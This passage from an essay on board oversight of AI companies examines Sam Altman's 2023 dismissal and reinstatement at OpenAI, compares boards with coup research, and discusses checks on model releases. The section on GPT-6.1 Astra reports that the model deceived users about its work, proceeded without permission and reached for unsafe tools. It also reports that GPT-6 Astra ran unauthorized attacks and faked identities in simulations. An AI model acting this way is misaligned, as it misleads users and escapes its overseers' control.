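At both Uber and WeWork, the leading investors wanted the founder gone, whereas at OpenAI they wanted Altman back. That makes investor backing the better explanation, but other differences could also account for the outcomes. Employees at Uber and WeWork, unlike those at OpenAI, had read the case against their founders in public before the removal. Keeping the founder endangered the value of employees' shares at Uber and WeWork, while dismissing him endangered it at OpenAI. Nobody offered to hire all of Uber's staff under Kalanick.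 Both founders also agreed to resign, Neumann with a very large payment, so neither had to be forced out.

A defender of the preparation view can reply that winning over investors is part of preparing. But if preparation includes getting the agreement of everyone who could reverse the decision, the view becomes true by definition. It is also little help to a board meant to restrain commercial pressure, because a board that can dismiss a leader only when investors agree will be least useful when safety and profit conflict. McCauley told the court that she had believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors".

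These two cases were chosen because the removals held, so they cannot show how often prepared boards win or which of these differences mattered. They do show that a founder with a majority of votes can be made to leave, that a petition from a twelfth of the staff can fail to bring a founder back, and that a removal can survive two months without a permanent successor.

### How to tell a botched removal from a hopeless one

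Murati is the main evidence that OpenAI's directors could not have won by explaining why they removed Altman. She knew their reasons, had supplied many of them, and still said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免：若他不回来，公司将解体* (2026). That statement also justifies her own conduct. Like Campbell, she seems to have acted more on what she expected to happen to the company than on her judgment of Altman. If many signatories did the same, the directors needed a believable plan for the following Monday even more than a list of grievances.

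Former employees could help settle this by saying anonymously what they would have done if Murati had taken the job and endorsed the decision on Friday. But their memories would be imperfect and biased by knowing the outcome. The messages employees sent one another that afternoon, before Microsoft made its offer, would be better evidence.

Microsoft's messages from the first hours matter just as much. Better preparation by the board could have changed what Microsoft's executives did if they first discussed working with Murati and turned to Altman only when the staff began to leave, but probably not if they set out to restore him before they knew what the staff would do. Reid Hoffman, an OpenAI investor who sat on Microsoft's board, later recalled that he had called around looking for embezzlement or sexual harassment and found nothing. This hints that some investors would have accepted only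 ordinary misconduct as a reason for removing Altman, however well the directors had documented a pattern of dishonesty.

The best evidence would come from other companies where the main investors opposed a leader's dismissal. If boards with a committed successor and a written case won noticeably more of those contests than boards without them, OpenAI's directors probably wasted a real chance of winning. If both kinds of board usually lost, the directors' mistakes made their defeat quicker and more embarrassing but did not cause it.

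## The view that a leader with staff support should usually stay

Better preparation might have helped OpenAI's directors win, but it would not have made their decision to dismiss Altman right. Many people who worked under him thought it was a mistake, including some who had their own complaints about him. They saw wide staff support as a strong reason to keep a leader, and thought directors should override it only for something grave and well documented.

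### What the people at OpenAI argued

Murati had doubts about how Altman led, yet she worked to bring him back. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she described her job during the crisis as providing continuity and stability, restoring order and getting the team back to work, 凤凰网科技 reports. In their letter, employees similarly accused the directors of putting OpenAI's mission at risk. Both Murati and the employees argued that removing Altman did more harm than the problems it was meant to solve, without claiming that he had always been honest.

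A defender of this view can add that staff see a leader at work every day, while outside directors have other jobs and hear mostly what executives choose to tell them. OpenAI's directors complained about this when they learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. They also relied heavily on a memo whose author had not checked much of it. Four people with such limited information could easily have been wrong, and neither the staff nor the public had elected them.

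The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet gave a reason to trust large groups. Suppose each of 700 employees has only a 55 percent chance of judging a leader correctly. If they judge independently, their majority will be right more than 99 percent of the time, more often than a well-informed director who is right 80 percent of the time. But the result depends on independence. If nine senior people judge independently and everyone else copies the majority of those nine, the whole staff will be right only 62 percent of the time.

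OpenAI's letter was probably somewhere in between. Murati and Sutskever were among the first to sign, so hundreds of later signatories could see that their managers had signed. Most of them also had no way to know whether Altman told the board the truth, which was what the directors cared about most. An engineer can judge whether the chief executive sets sensible priorities and keeps promises to the team, but has no view of what he told Helen Toner about a safety committee's approvals. Staff support is therefore decent evidence of competence but much weaker evidence of candor toward directors.

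### When a removal makes things more dangerous

Rosie Campbell signed the letter because she thought OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at a company that cared less about safety. Even a director who was sure Altman was a bad leader could find this reason persuasive.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a serious accident is 4 percent if the leader stays, 2 percent if he is removed and the staff stay under a successor, and 6 percent if they follow him to a company with weaker checks. If *q* is the probability that they follow him, the risk after removal is 2(1 − *q*) + 6*q*, or 2 + 4*q* percent, which is below 4 only when *q* is less than one-half. Directors who are right that the leader is more dangerous than a successor should therefore keep him if they think the staff will probably leave. If the risk at the other company is only 4.5 percent, removal is safer until *q*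 reaches 0.8.

The argument depends on how bad the alternative would have been, and nobody knows how a Microsoft subsidiary under Altman would have handled safety. The danger to OpenAI's safety work is easier to see, since Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led an important part of it, had both turned against the board. But Sutskever left the following year despite Altman's return.

This view also has a problem as a general rule. If boards always give way when staff threaten to leave with their leader, a leader needs only a standing job offer from a rich competitor to be safe from dismissal. The threat becomes more effective the worse that competitor's safety record is.

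### Whether fear of dismissal makes leaders hide things

Directors depend on the chief executive for most of what they know about the company. A chief executive who expects to be fired over bad news has a reason to keep it from them. He may also prefer weaker subordinates who could not replace him, as rulers who fear coups sometimes do. In an AI company, he might avoid appointing an able head of safety whom the board would believe.

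Suppose a leader who reports a skipped safety review faces a 20 percent chance of dismissal. If he conceals it, he has a 30 percent chance of being caught, and directors who catch him dismiss him half the time. Concealment then carries a 15 percent risk of dismissal, so he stays quiet. His choice depends on which conduct is more likely to get him dismissed, so the directors could encourage reporting without making his job more secure in general. They could promise not to dismiss anyone over a problem he reports promptly, and to dismiss anyone they catch hiding one. Reporting would then carry no risk and concealment a 30 percent risk. A board that could never dismiss the leader could not carry out the second promise. The leader would also have to believe the directors, which is harder if they have already dismissed somebody without warning.

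### Whom the company is supposed to serve

The obvious objection is that many OpenAI employees had a financial interest in keeping Altman, since his removal endangered a share sale that stood to make them a lot of money. Much of the risk from a badly run AI company would fall on people who have no say in who runs it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal obligations, covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. Nearly all the victims of such an incident would be people outside the company.

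Defenders can fairly reply that having money at stake doesn't make the staff's judgment wrong. A disaster would affect staff like everyone else, and some joined because they worried about the technology. The directors did not represent the public in any ordinary sense either, because the public had not chosen them and could not remove them. A company that has lost its staff also cannot carry out its mission.

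The two sides disagree in part about what kind of organization an AI company is. People who give great weight to staff support tend to treat the company as a joint effort by those who build it, which benefits the public when they work well together. Their critics treat it more like a trust that insiders run for outsiders. Few would let a ministry's civil servants choose the minister, however well they knew the candidates. OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, "benefits all of humanity", which fits the critics' view better. On that view, the employees' letter was important evidence about whether the dismissal could last, but it could not determine whether the dismissal was right.

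### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Someone who accepts the critics' point can still doubt that dismissal is the right response. Dismissal relies on a check on people, which lets somebody replace the person in charge. A company can also have checks on decisions, which let somebody stop or delay a particular act, such as the release of a model, without replacing the leader. If these checks work well enough, a board may seldom need to fight over the leader.

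On September 28, 2026, for example, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help, but it was more deceptive than the previous model and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to proceed without asking permission, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

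Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). The news reports say OpenAI decided to shelve the model, but they do not name the person or committee that made the decision.

OpenAI's published rules indicate who could have made the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results and safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards insufficient, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Peters, in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, reported in 2024 that OpenAI was also giving a board committee the authority to delay a launch until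 safety concerns were addressed. The committee's members at the time included Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman. It is unclear whether either procedure determined what happened to Astra, whose reported faults were in honesty and obedience and not necessarily among the severe risks the framework covers.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision and argues that it is less likely to have been a publicity stunt because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. But Jackson thinks it is negligent to let any private company make this decision, given how much the company gains from having the best model on the market. That criticism applies to a safety-minded board almost as much as to a chief executive.

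The standard was not especially high, either. Jackson notes that Britain's AI Security Institute reported the same day on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models and created fake identities to deceive software developers.

### Why a product is easier to stop than a leader

A company that shelves a model carries on much as before, since it doesn't have to appoint a new leader and nobody has to decide whether to follow one. A few people with control over the launch can keep the model unreleased by refusing to proceed. A leader's dismissal, however, lasts only if managers, staff and investors all keep cooperating with a replacement.

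Staff who object to a product also don't have to guess which side will win. An engineer who reports that a model lies about its work is doing her job, but if she supports the chief executive's dismissal, she has picked a side and may suffer for it. The researchers who raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, didn't have to say anything about Altman. Employees who would never help remove a popular leader may therefore be quite willing to help stop one of his products.

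The evidence is also easier to explain. Testers can run two models on the same tasks and compare how often each misreports what it did. A pattern of behavior like the one that worried OpenAI's directors in 2023 is much harder to demonstrate.

Stopping a product is also only a partial loss. According to Jackson, OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same underlying model, so most of the work was not wasted. OpenAI did make the announcement a day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, but these harms were small compared with the possible loss of nearly the whole staff.

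### The leader's consent

Altman publicly supported slowing down in 2026. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that he had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. When OpenAI paused some work on its models in August, he wrote that the company had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. These episodes are good evidence that OpenAI can stop a product when its chief executive is willing, but they provide little evidence about what would happen if he objected.

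Consent to limits can also weaken under competition. In a post in late November, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, and they wanted all developers to accept common limits, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may already relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor. These conditions are substantive, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

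A leader who wants to override a check on his decisions has to consider how the board could respond. Suppose he values releasing a model against a committee's orders at 10 and keeping his job at 40, and there is a 50 percent chance that the directors would try to dismiss him. If a dismissal has a 60 percent chance of holding, his expected loss is 0.5 × 0.6 × 40, or 12, so he obeys the committee. If it has only a 20 percent chance, his expected loss is 4, so he releases the model. The committee has the same legal authority in both cases, but it can only advise him unless something deters him from ignoring it, such as the threat of dismissal, engineers who would refuse to carry out the launch, or a regulator with the power to punish it.

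OpenAI's earlier history is mixed evidence. When Murati made sure that a new model went through its safety review, a check on a decision worked without a fight over the leader. But if Keach Hagey's account of the GPT-4 approvals is right, the directors turned to dismissal partly because they could no longer trust what Altman told them about such checks. OpenAI's board committee relies on briefings from company leadership, so it could have the same problem. The best evidence that such checks work would be a case in which the committee blocked a release that the chief executive openly wanted, and the model stayed unreleased.

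## Whether findings about armies apply to companies

Research on coups can help an AI company's directors only if managers and engineers respond to the same pressures as officers and soldiers. Companies differ from armies in that nobody uses force, courts enforce contracts, staff can leave for a competitor, investors can sell their shares, and directors can lawfully remove the leader. Some of these differences help the board and others help the leader.

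### No violence, and a lawful route

Directors can start a removal more easily than plotters can start a coup, because they don't face violence if they fail. They may lose their seats, but they don't risk prison or execution. Managers who side with them also risk less. If the manager in the earlier example loses only 6 points for backing a losing board, instead of 20, she will side with the board once its chance of winning reaches 58 percent, rather than 76 percent.

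It also makes a removal harder to finish. Soldiers who seize a president can jail or exile him, which leaves his supporters with nobody to fight for. A dismissed chief executive can still contact his supporters, and Altman was negotiating his return by the next morning. Dismissed chief executives also have good reason to fight. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, cites research showing that those who go on to run another company lead one that is 90 percent smaller and pays them much less.

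A board's greatest advantage over coup plotters is probably that it can remove a leader lawfully. When directors follow the company's rules, banks, suppliers and courts recognize the person they appoint, whereas coup plotters have to win that recognition. But reinstating a leader can be just as lawful as dismissing one, as it was when Altman returned to OpenAI.

The law also makes it easier for a company leader to get rid of opponents. A president who purges his generals risks a coup, but a chief executive can replace senior managers as ordinary business. *Nearly 60% of CEOs plan to replace a senior leader* (Dunham, 2026) reports that most chief executives planned to do this within six months, and that experts consider this turnover normal. Few of these plans are likely to be about loyalty, but with so much routine turnover, directors might not notice a purge.

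### Promises that courts enforce

A company's board can make more believable promises than coup plotters can. It can sign contracts guaranteeing employees' pay or severance under a new leader, and employees can sue if the board breaks them. It can also pay the leader to leave without resisting, as SoftBank did with Adam Neumann at WeWork.

The leader's contract is seldom much of an obstacle to removal. Ferreira and Li (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, note that most companies employ their chief executives at will, so the executives have no protection against dismissal. US tax law also penalizes very large severance payments, which in practice limits them to about three times base salary.

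Enforceable contracts therefore make it easier to remove a leader, but they do not guarantee that employees will stay. Courts may award damages against an employee who breaks a contract, but they will not normally order her to keep working.

### Staff who can leave and investors who can sell

Soldiers can desert, but a whole unit can rarely move to another army for better pay. Engineers at an AI company can come close to doing this by leaving together for a competitor, and their ability to do so can hurt a leader or protect one.

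People who dislike a leader tend to leave one at a time, as other jobs come up. The company loses their skills, and the board loses people who might have supported it in a later contest. Steady departures can therefore have some of the effect of a purge without any effort by the leader. Sutskever and Murati, for example, both left OpenAI within a year of Altman's return. A leader's admirers, by contrast, can threaten to leave on the same day for the same place, because they have someone to follow. The freedom to leave therefore protects a popular leader faster and more strongly than it puts pressure on an unpopular one.

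Boards seem to take account of what staff think. Danni Wang and four colleagues studied 338 companies from 2010 to 2018, using employees' ratings of their chief executives on the review site Glassdoor. Strategic Management Society's *New study describes how employee opinion impacts CEO dismissal* reports that boards were less likely to dismiss leaders with higher ratings. The relationship was stronger when the company was performing well, and weaker when the chief executive was already powerful. Directors may see the same faults as the staff, so the ratings did not necessarily influence them. If they did, staff approval would probably protect the leader of a fast-growing AI company more than it protects most chief executives.

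Investors' freedom to sell their shares helps whichever side they favor, the leader or the board. Selling shares in a listed company does not take money out of it, but heavy selling lowers the share price and puts pressure on directors. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, found that chief executives were more likely to leave around the time institutional investors sold their stakes. A board that dismissed a leader whom investors admired would face the same pressure, but in the leader's favor.

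### Do chief executives fill their boards with allies?

Hafez al-Asad and Saddam Hussein gave sensitive posts to people who depended on them. Chief executives usually cannot appoint directors alone, but they often influence who is chosen.

*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) tested whether chief executives are better protected from removal when more of the directors joined the board after the chief executive took office. The paper calls these directors "co-opted". It used data from 1996 to 2010 on companies in the S&P 1500, an index of US firms, and found that the average board was 47 percent co-opted. Because companies often describe firings as voluntary, the paper counted a departure as forced if the chief executive was under 60. By that rule, 2.5 percent of chief executives were forced out each year.

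The researchers then measured how strongly poor share returns predicted a forced departure. This link was almost two-thirds weaker on a board with co-option one standard deviation above average, at about 79 percent, than on a board with average co-option. On a fully co-opted board it nearly disappeared. The overall share of independent directors made no clear difference, but independent directors who had joined before the chief executive were associated with a stronger link.

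Successful leaders may last longer and so see more directors join, which would make co-option look more protective than it is. Coles and his colleagues tested for this using a 2002 change in stock exchange rules that forced some companies to appoint new independent directors. The change raised co-option for reasons unrelated to the leader's success, and the results were broadly the same.

The study shows that co-opted boards react less to poor returns, but it doesn't show that they dismiss fewer leaders. At companies whose shares matched the market, forced departures increased with co-option. This may be an artifact, because the estimate leaves out companies that never had a forced departure, and co-option usually rises until the leader goes. The measure of co-option is also crude. Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021, two years after Altman became chief executive, so she would count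 as co-opted even though she voted to dismiss him.

You, Shin and Chung (2023), in *Can powerful allies protect the CEO against performance declines?*, looked more directly for alliances on S&P 500 boards from 1998 to 2018 by identifying directors who shared characteristics such as gender, race, age or background with the chief executive. A powerful group of such directors reduced the chief executive's risk of dismissal, especially when the company's performance declined. A group without power had no significant effect.

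The researchers think these directors close ranks because they fear losing an ally and the favors that come with the relationship. De Bruin similarly found that a ruler's second force fights because it fears being disbanded. However, board records cannot show what the directors feared.

Boards may simply keep powerful leaders because they are useful. Zheng, in *Powerful CEOs in uncertain times*, found that powerful chief executives were less likely to be dismissed when conditions were uncertain, and that they performed better without being paid more. Zheng suggests that they act faster and share more information with their boards, perhaps because they feel secure. *The bright side of co-opted boards* similarly links co-opted directors to innovation. AI companies operate in very uncertain conditions, so their directors could have good reasons to keep a powerful leader.

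There is less evidence that companies trade competence for loyalty, as threatened rulers do. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* covered about 600 US directors. Of these, 81 percent rated fit with the board's culture as very important in a new director, and only 27 percent said the same of specialized expertise. But a director who fits in may be highly competent, and may be loyal to the other directors rather than to the chief executive.

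### Why boards fire so few chief executives

Taylor (2010) estimated how reluctant boards are to dismiss a leader in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* In his model, directors gradually learn how able the chief executive is, and fire one who seems bad enough to justify the cost of a replacement. Boards of large US companies fired about 2 percent of chief executives a year, and Taylor calculated how high that cost would have to be for the model to match this rate.

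In his own summary, Taylor puts the cost of each dismissal at $200 million or more. Knowledge at Wharton gives about $1.3 billion, of which only $300 million was a real cost to the company, such as severance and disruption. Taylor attributes the other $1 billion to entrenchment, meaning burdens on directors that shareholders do not share, such as stress or the loss of a friend. Without entrenchment, the model predicts that boards would fire 13 percent of chief executives a year.

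Taylor inferred the $1 billion from how rarely boards fired anyone and did not observe the directors' motives. If some boards kept a leader because they expected the staff to walk out, the losses they feared would never appear in the accounts of the companies that did fire someone, so the model could classify a reasonable fear as entrenchment. Taylor also notes that shareholders may accept some entrenchment in advance to attract a talented leader. He found almost no entrenchment in the larger half of the S&P 500, possibly because those directors care more about their public reputations.

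Jenter and Lewellen think boards are less timid than the low firing rate suggests. They studied 2,727 departures from US companies between 1993 and 2011. They assumed that departures at the best-performing companies had nothing to do with poor performance and used them as a baseline, rather than trying to decide which departures were firings.

In one estimate, 7.7 percent of chief executives left each year in the best-performing tenth of companies, and 18.7 percent in the worst-performing tenth. In the worst tenth, the yearly chance that poor performance would cause a chief executive to leave was therefore (0.187 − 0.077)/(1 − 0.077), or about 12 percent. Dividing by 1 − 0.077 allows for leaders who would have left anyway. Across all companies, poor performance caused between 38 and 55 percent of departures, about twice the share that researchers usually classify as forced.

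Long-serving leaders appear less entrenched under this method than under the usual classification. The usual classification shows the rate of forced departures falling from 4.6 percent in a leader's second year to 1.0 percent after 17 years or more. The rate of departures caused by poor performance fell only from 7.0 to 5.3 percent over the same span. Much of the apparent entrenchment arises because researchers assume that older leaders retired voluntarily. Founders left after poor performance at least as often as other chief executives.

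However, founders were much less likely than other CEOs to leave for reasons unrelated to performance. Jenter and Lewellen suggest that founders may not want to retire while the company is doing well, or that boards find it hard to force them out over anything except poor returns. This finding is less encouraging for an AI company's board worried about safety, which may need to remove a founder while returns are excellent.

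A booming industry probably makes it harder to remove a chief executive. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan examined 1,590 departures from 1993 to 2001. When an industry's performance fell from the 75th to the 25th percentile, the chance of a forced departure rose by about half, even though no single chief executive controls an industry. This suggests that boards hold leaders responsible for market conditions, so they probably also credit them for a boom.

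CEOs can lose their jobs even when their companies perform well. Ewen (2026), in *CEO exits due to misconduct have doubled compared to 2024*, reports a sharp rise in departures over leaders' conduct. The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025) reports that the yearly rate of leadership changes in the top three-quarters of S&P 500 companies by shareholder return rose from 7 to 12 percent in 2025, compared with 14 percent in the bottom quarter. But many of these changes were planned successions, and the increase may not last. Russell Reynolds' *Global CEO Turnover Index* shows that S&P 500 departures fell from 36 in the first half of 2025 to 30 in the first half of 2026.

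### The missing failures

Coup researchers count failed attempts as well as successful ones, so they can estimate what makes an attempt succeed. Studies of chief executives mostly count departures. Jenter and Lewellen, for instance, recorded a departure whenever the chief executive listed in a database changed. If a board dismissed a leader and reinstated them within a week, the dismissal would probably not be recorded.

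The company studies show which leaders are likely to leave, but they provide little evidence on whether a removal will last or the board will reverse it. News outlets cover famous reversals, as in ABC 10 News' *Jensen Huang was reinstated at Nvidia. What happened to other ousted CEOs?* (2026), but a few such cases are not enough to estimate how often removals last.

### When the chief executive asks an AI instead of the board

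Directors learn about a chief executive when they hear what he or she needs help with. Ferreira and Li built a theoretical model of what happens when AI can give that help instead. They worked out how a rational leader and company would behave but did not test the result on actual dismissals.

In the model, a chief executive faces a business problem, such as whether to buy another company. Half the time she can solve it herself. If she can't, she can ask the board for help, but asking reveals that she couldn't solve it. A tough board will then replace her, because a newcomer is likely to be more capable.

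Let *π* be the chance that the board is tough, *w* the chief executive's bonus for a good outcome, and *B* the value she places on keeping her job. In the paper's illustration, the board's help produces a good outcome 60 percent of the time. Asking for help brings her an average gain of 0.6*w* and an average loss of *πB*, so she asks only if *π* is no higher than 0.6*w*/*B*. With a bonus of 0.04 and a job worth 0.048, the limit is 0.5, so shareholders who want her to be open with the board must choose one that will let her keep her job at least half the time.

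Now suppose she can privately consult an AI that solves 20 percent of the problems she cannot. Asking the board is then only 0.4*w* better than asking the AI. The company can also cut her bonus to about 0.033, because a safer job makes up for lower pay. The limit on *π* then falls to about 0.28. Because she needs help half the time, her chance of dismissal falls from 25 percent to about 14 percent. If the AI also makes her 50 percent better at solving problems herself, her chance of dismissal falls to about 8 percent, partly because she needs help less often.

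Directors can use AI too, but in the model this only partly restores their oversight unless AI helps them more than it helps the chief executive. Ferreira argues in a post for the European Corporate Governance Institute that this is unlikely, because chief executives use AI daily while most independent directors work part-time.

The model assumes that shareholders choose a friendlier board so that the chief executive keeps consulting it. If they kept a tough board, she would stop asking for help, and the directors would have less evidence for dismissing her. The model also assumes that the board gives better help than the AI. Once that is no longer true, she has no reason to consult the board about such problems. AI is improving quickly enough to make this a serious possibility.

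Ferreira and Li's argument applies best to problems that a leader lacks the skill to solve. A leader who conceals a skipped safety review has a motive that better advice would not necessarily change. But directors who hear less about ordinary business will also have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong.

### Is there a second army inside a company?

A company division can affect whether a leader's dismissal holds by working for the successor or refusing to, though it cannot use force as a ruler's second army can.

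A second research group that reports directly to the chief executive and competes with the first for computing power would probably protect him from removal, even if he created it only to build better products. Its members may expect a successor to merge the two groups, which gives them a reason to defend him. Rivalry between the groups may also make it harder for senior managers to unite against him.

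A safety unit could protect either the leader or the board, depending on who chooses its head and sets its budget. If the leader does, its members depend on him like everyone else in the company. A unit controlled by the board can give directors information that has not passed through the leader, and it may be willing to keep working after he leaves. But a unit with a tenth of the staff could not run the company if most of the other employees left.

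Commitment to safety is also not enough to make a unit side with the board, since Sutskever and Jan Leike both turned against OpenAI's directors in 2023. A safety unit would be a more reliable counterweight if its funding and computing power were secure whatever happened to the leader.

The closest thing to a second army in that crisis was Microsoft's proposed subsidiary, which OpenAI's board would not have controlled. It protected Altman, though he had not built it for that purpose. Microsoft, a rich business partner, offered it within a weekend, whereas a ruler may spend years creating a force that can resist a coup.

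### Which findings transfer

The table compares the main findings about states with the evidence on companies.

| Finding about states | How well it transfers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders are safer when people who depend on them hold key posts | Well | Co-opted boards respond less to poor returns, and powerful allies reduce the risk of dismissal |
| People tend to back the side they expect to win | In part | Managers face similar incentives, but staff can also leave, and many may sincerely support the leader |
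| People resist a removal when they cannot trust promises about what follows | In part | Courts enforce some promises, but a board cannot guarantee growth or outside investment |
| Counterbalancing makes a removal less likely to succeed | In part | A rival group or outside employer can play a similar role, but nobody has measured the effect |
| Threatened leaders choose weaker subordinates | In part | The incentive exists, but the company evidence is thin |
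| Purging officers can provoke a coup | In part | Replacing managers is routine, but an attempt to push out a director may prompt the board to act |
| Keeping officers apart makes it harder for them to combine | Hardly at all | Hundreds of employees can organize online within days |
| A second armed force raises the risk of civil war | Not at all | Neither side in a company has an army |
| Estimated success rates for coups | Not at all | Company studies rarely record failed dismissals, and the two kinds of removal work too differently |

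## Why employees back a leader, and when they resist one

A board that wants a dismissal to last needs to know whether employees back the leader because they believe in the leader, stand to gain money, fear reprisal or expect everyone else to do the same. A written account of misconduct might change the mind of an engineer who admires the leader, but it would do little to sway one who can't sell her shares unless the leader returns.

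### Belief in the leader, the team or the mission

On the Saturday night after Altman's dismissal, most OpenAI employees publicly declared their support for him and Brockman, in what SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, called "the night of a hundred hearts". This was before Microsoft had publicly offered anyone a job and before anyone had published the letter demanding that the directors resign. The timing suggests that many employees really wanted Altman back. But Murati joined in even though she had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo against him, so people could evidently support Altman in public while having serious complaints about him.

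Some employees probably cared more about their colleagues or their work than about Altman. Helen Toner said in a podcast interview, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, that some staff loved their team, did not want to lose their jobs and cared about what they were building. Rosie Campbell, who signed the letter, testified that computing power was necessary for OpenAI's commercial products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site.

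An employee attached to her colleagues will tend to follow whoever seems able to keep them together. In November 2023 that was Altman, so her support for him looked the same as an admirer's. A board could win her over with a credible successor, even if it didn't persuade her that Altman had been dishonest.

### Money and the share sale

OpenAI's employees had a lot to lose. Base salaries typically started at $300,000, with shares worth about $2 million over four years, according to Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, which summarizes a December 2023 Business Insider report. The investors in the tender offer had not yet paid when the board dismissed Altman, and Fortune (2023) judged the sale "as good as dead" without him.

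A hypothetical employee holds $2 million in shares. She has a 90 percent chance of selling them if the leader stays and a 20 percent chance if he goes. She can expect $1.8 million from the sale if he stays and $400,000 if he goes, so his removal costs her $1.4 million on average. That is more than four and a half years of base salary at $300,000.

This overstates her loss, because she still owns any shares she cannot sell. If unsold shares keep half their value, she expects a total of $1.9 million if the leader stays and $1.2 million if he goes, a loss of $700,000.

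Even $1.4 million gives her only a weak reason to sign a petition. If her signature raises the chance of the leader's return by a tenth of a percentage point, her expected gain from signing is $1,400. A manager with the same shares who can bring a whole team along, raising the chance by 5 percentage points, has an expected gain of $70,000. Money is therefore a better explanation for a few senior people organizing a petition than for hundreds of others signing it.

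A board can reduce this motive if it can save the sale. If the chance of selling fell only to 80 percent, the employee's expected loss would shrink from $1.4 million to $200,000. OpenAI's directors could not promise to save the sale, because Thrive Capital decided whether to buy.

Employees told Business Insider that the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff. They thought Microsoft was slow, its promise to match their pay was only verbal, and one doubted that it would compensate them for the shares they would lose. If most of them felt this way, Microsoft's offer was less attractive than it looked from outside, and the signatories were counting on the directors to give in. But they said so after they had won, when it was easier to call the threat a bluff than to admit they had been ready to leave. The directors had no way to check at the time, and if they had held out and been wrong, OpenAI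 would have lost most of its staff.

### Fear, and the pressure to sign

Toner said fear was a major reason employees supported Altman. She said that people had seen him retaliate against critics, and that those with the worst experiences found it hard to object when their colleagues began calling for his return. Bret Taylor, by then chair of OpenAI's board, did not address this claim in his reply, but cited WilmerHale's review and said that more than 95 percent of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. That figure is consistent with her claim, since frightened employees would also have asked for it.

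Her account also has a weakness, because she had lost the contest and had a reason to explain the letter as something other than a judgment of the board. Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign, which partly supports her, but pressure from colleagues is different from fear of what Altman might do later. Another employee told the outlet that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake, which is evidence of a financial motive, not of fear.

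Expectations and fear can reinforce each other. On the Monday, the number of signatures rose from about 650 to 730 out of 770, The Decoder (2023) reported, leaving about forty people who had not signed. Suppose a returning leader would punish at most twenty people who refused to sign. When half the staff have not signed, each of them has about a 5 percent chance of being punished, but when only forty are left, the chance is 50 percent. The last people to sign have the most to fear from refusing, although their signatures hardly affect the outcome.

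Toner also said employees heard that either Altman would return immediately with a board of his choosing or the company would be destroyed. Neither happened. Altman returned without a board seat and accepted an investigation. But an employee who believed those were the only possible outcomes could sign the letter without admiring Altman, fearing him or thinking about her shares.

All four motives lead to the same signature, but they predict different reactions to a change in circumstances.

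| Main motive | Support for the leader should fall if | Support should survive |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Staff see convincing evidence of misconduct | A secret ballot |
| Money | The share sale goes ahead without the leader | Evidence of misconduct |
| Fear | Staff can vote secretly | A guaranteed share sale |
| Expectation that others will side with the leader | Prominent colleagues openly back the board | Evidence that each person sees only in private |

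Nobody ran any of these tests at OpenAI. The share sale and the wish to keep the company together probably mattered most, because several employees gave these reasons and both applied to nearly all staff. The evidence that employees acted out of fear comes mainly from one former director, though frightened people are the least likely to talk.

### Staff challenge Greg Brockman over a donation

In 2026 OpenAI's staff put pressure on Brockman, one of the two men they had fought to bring back. He and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The group supported candidates friendly to the AI industry and campaigned against some who wanted stricter regulation. It had said the couple would give another $25 million that year.

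Brockman said the donation was personal. Employees still criticized it as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). On June 1, Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, showed staff a draft of a blog post on the company's political position, according to internal messages described in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). In the published post, OpenAI denied that any outside political group spoke for it.

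The post did not settle the matter, and employees challenged Brockman for days on the company's internal Slack. Ten days after OpenAI published the post, he told them that he felt terrible about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time". His statement became public only when The New York Times reported it on September 30.

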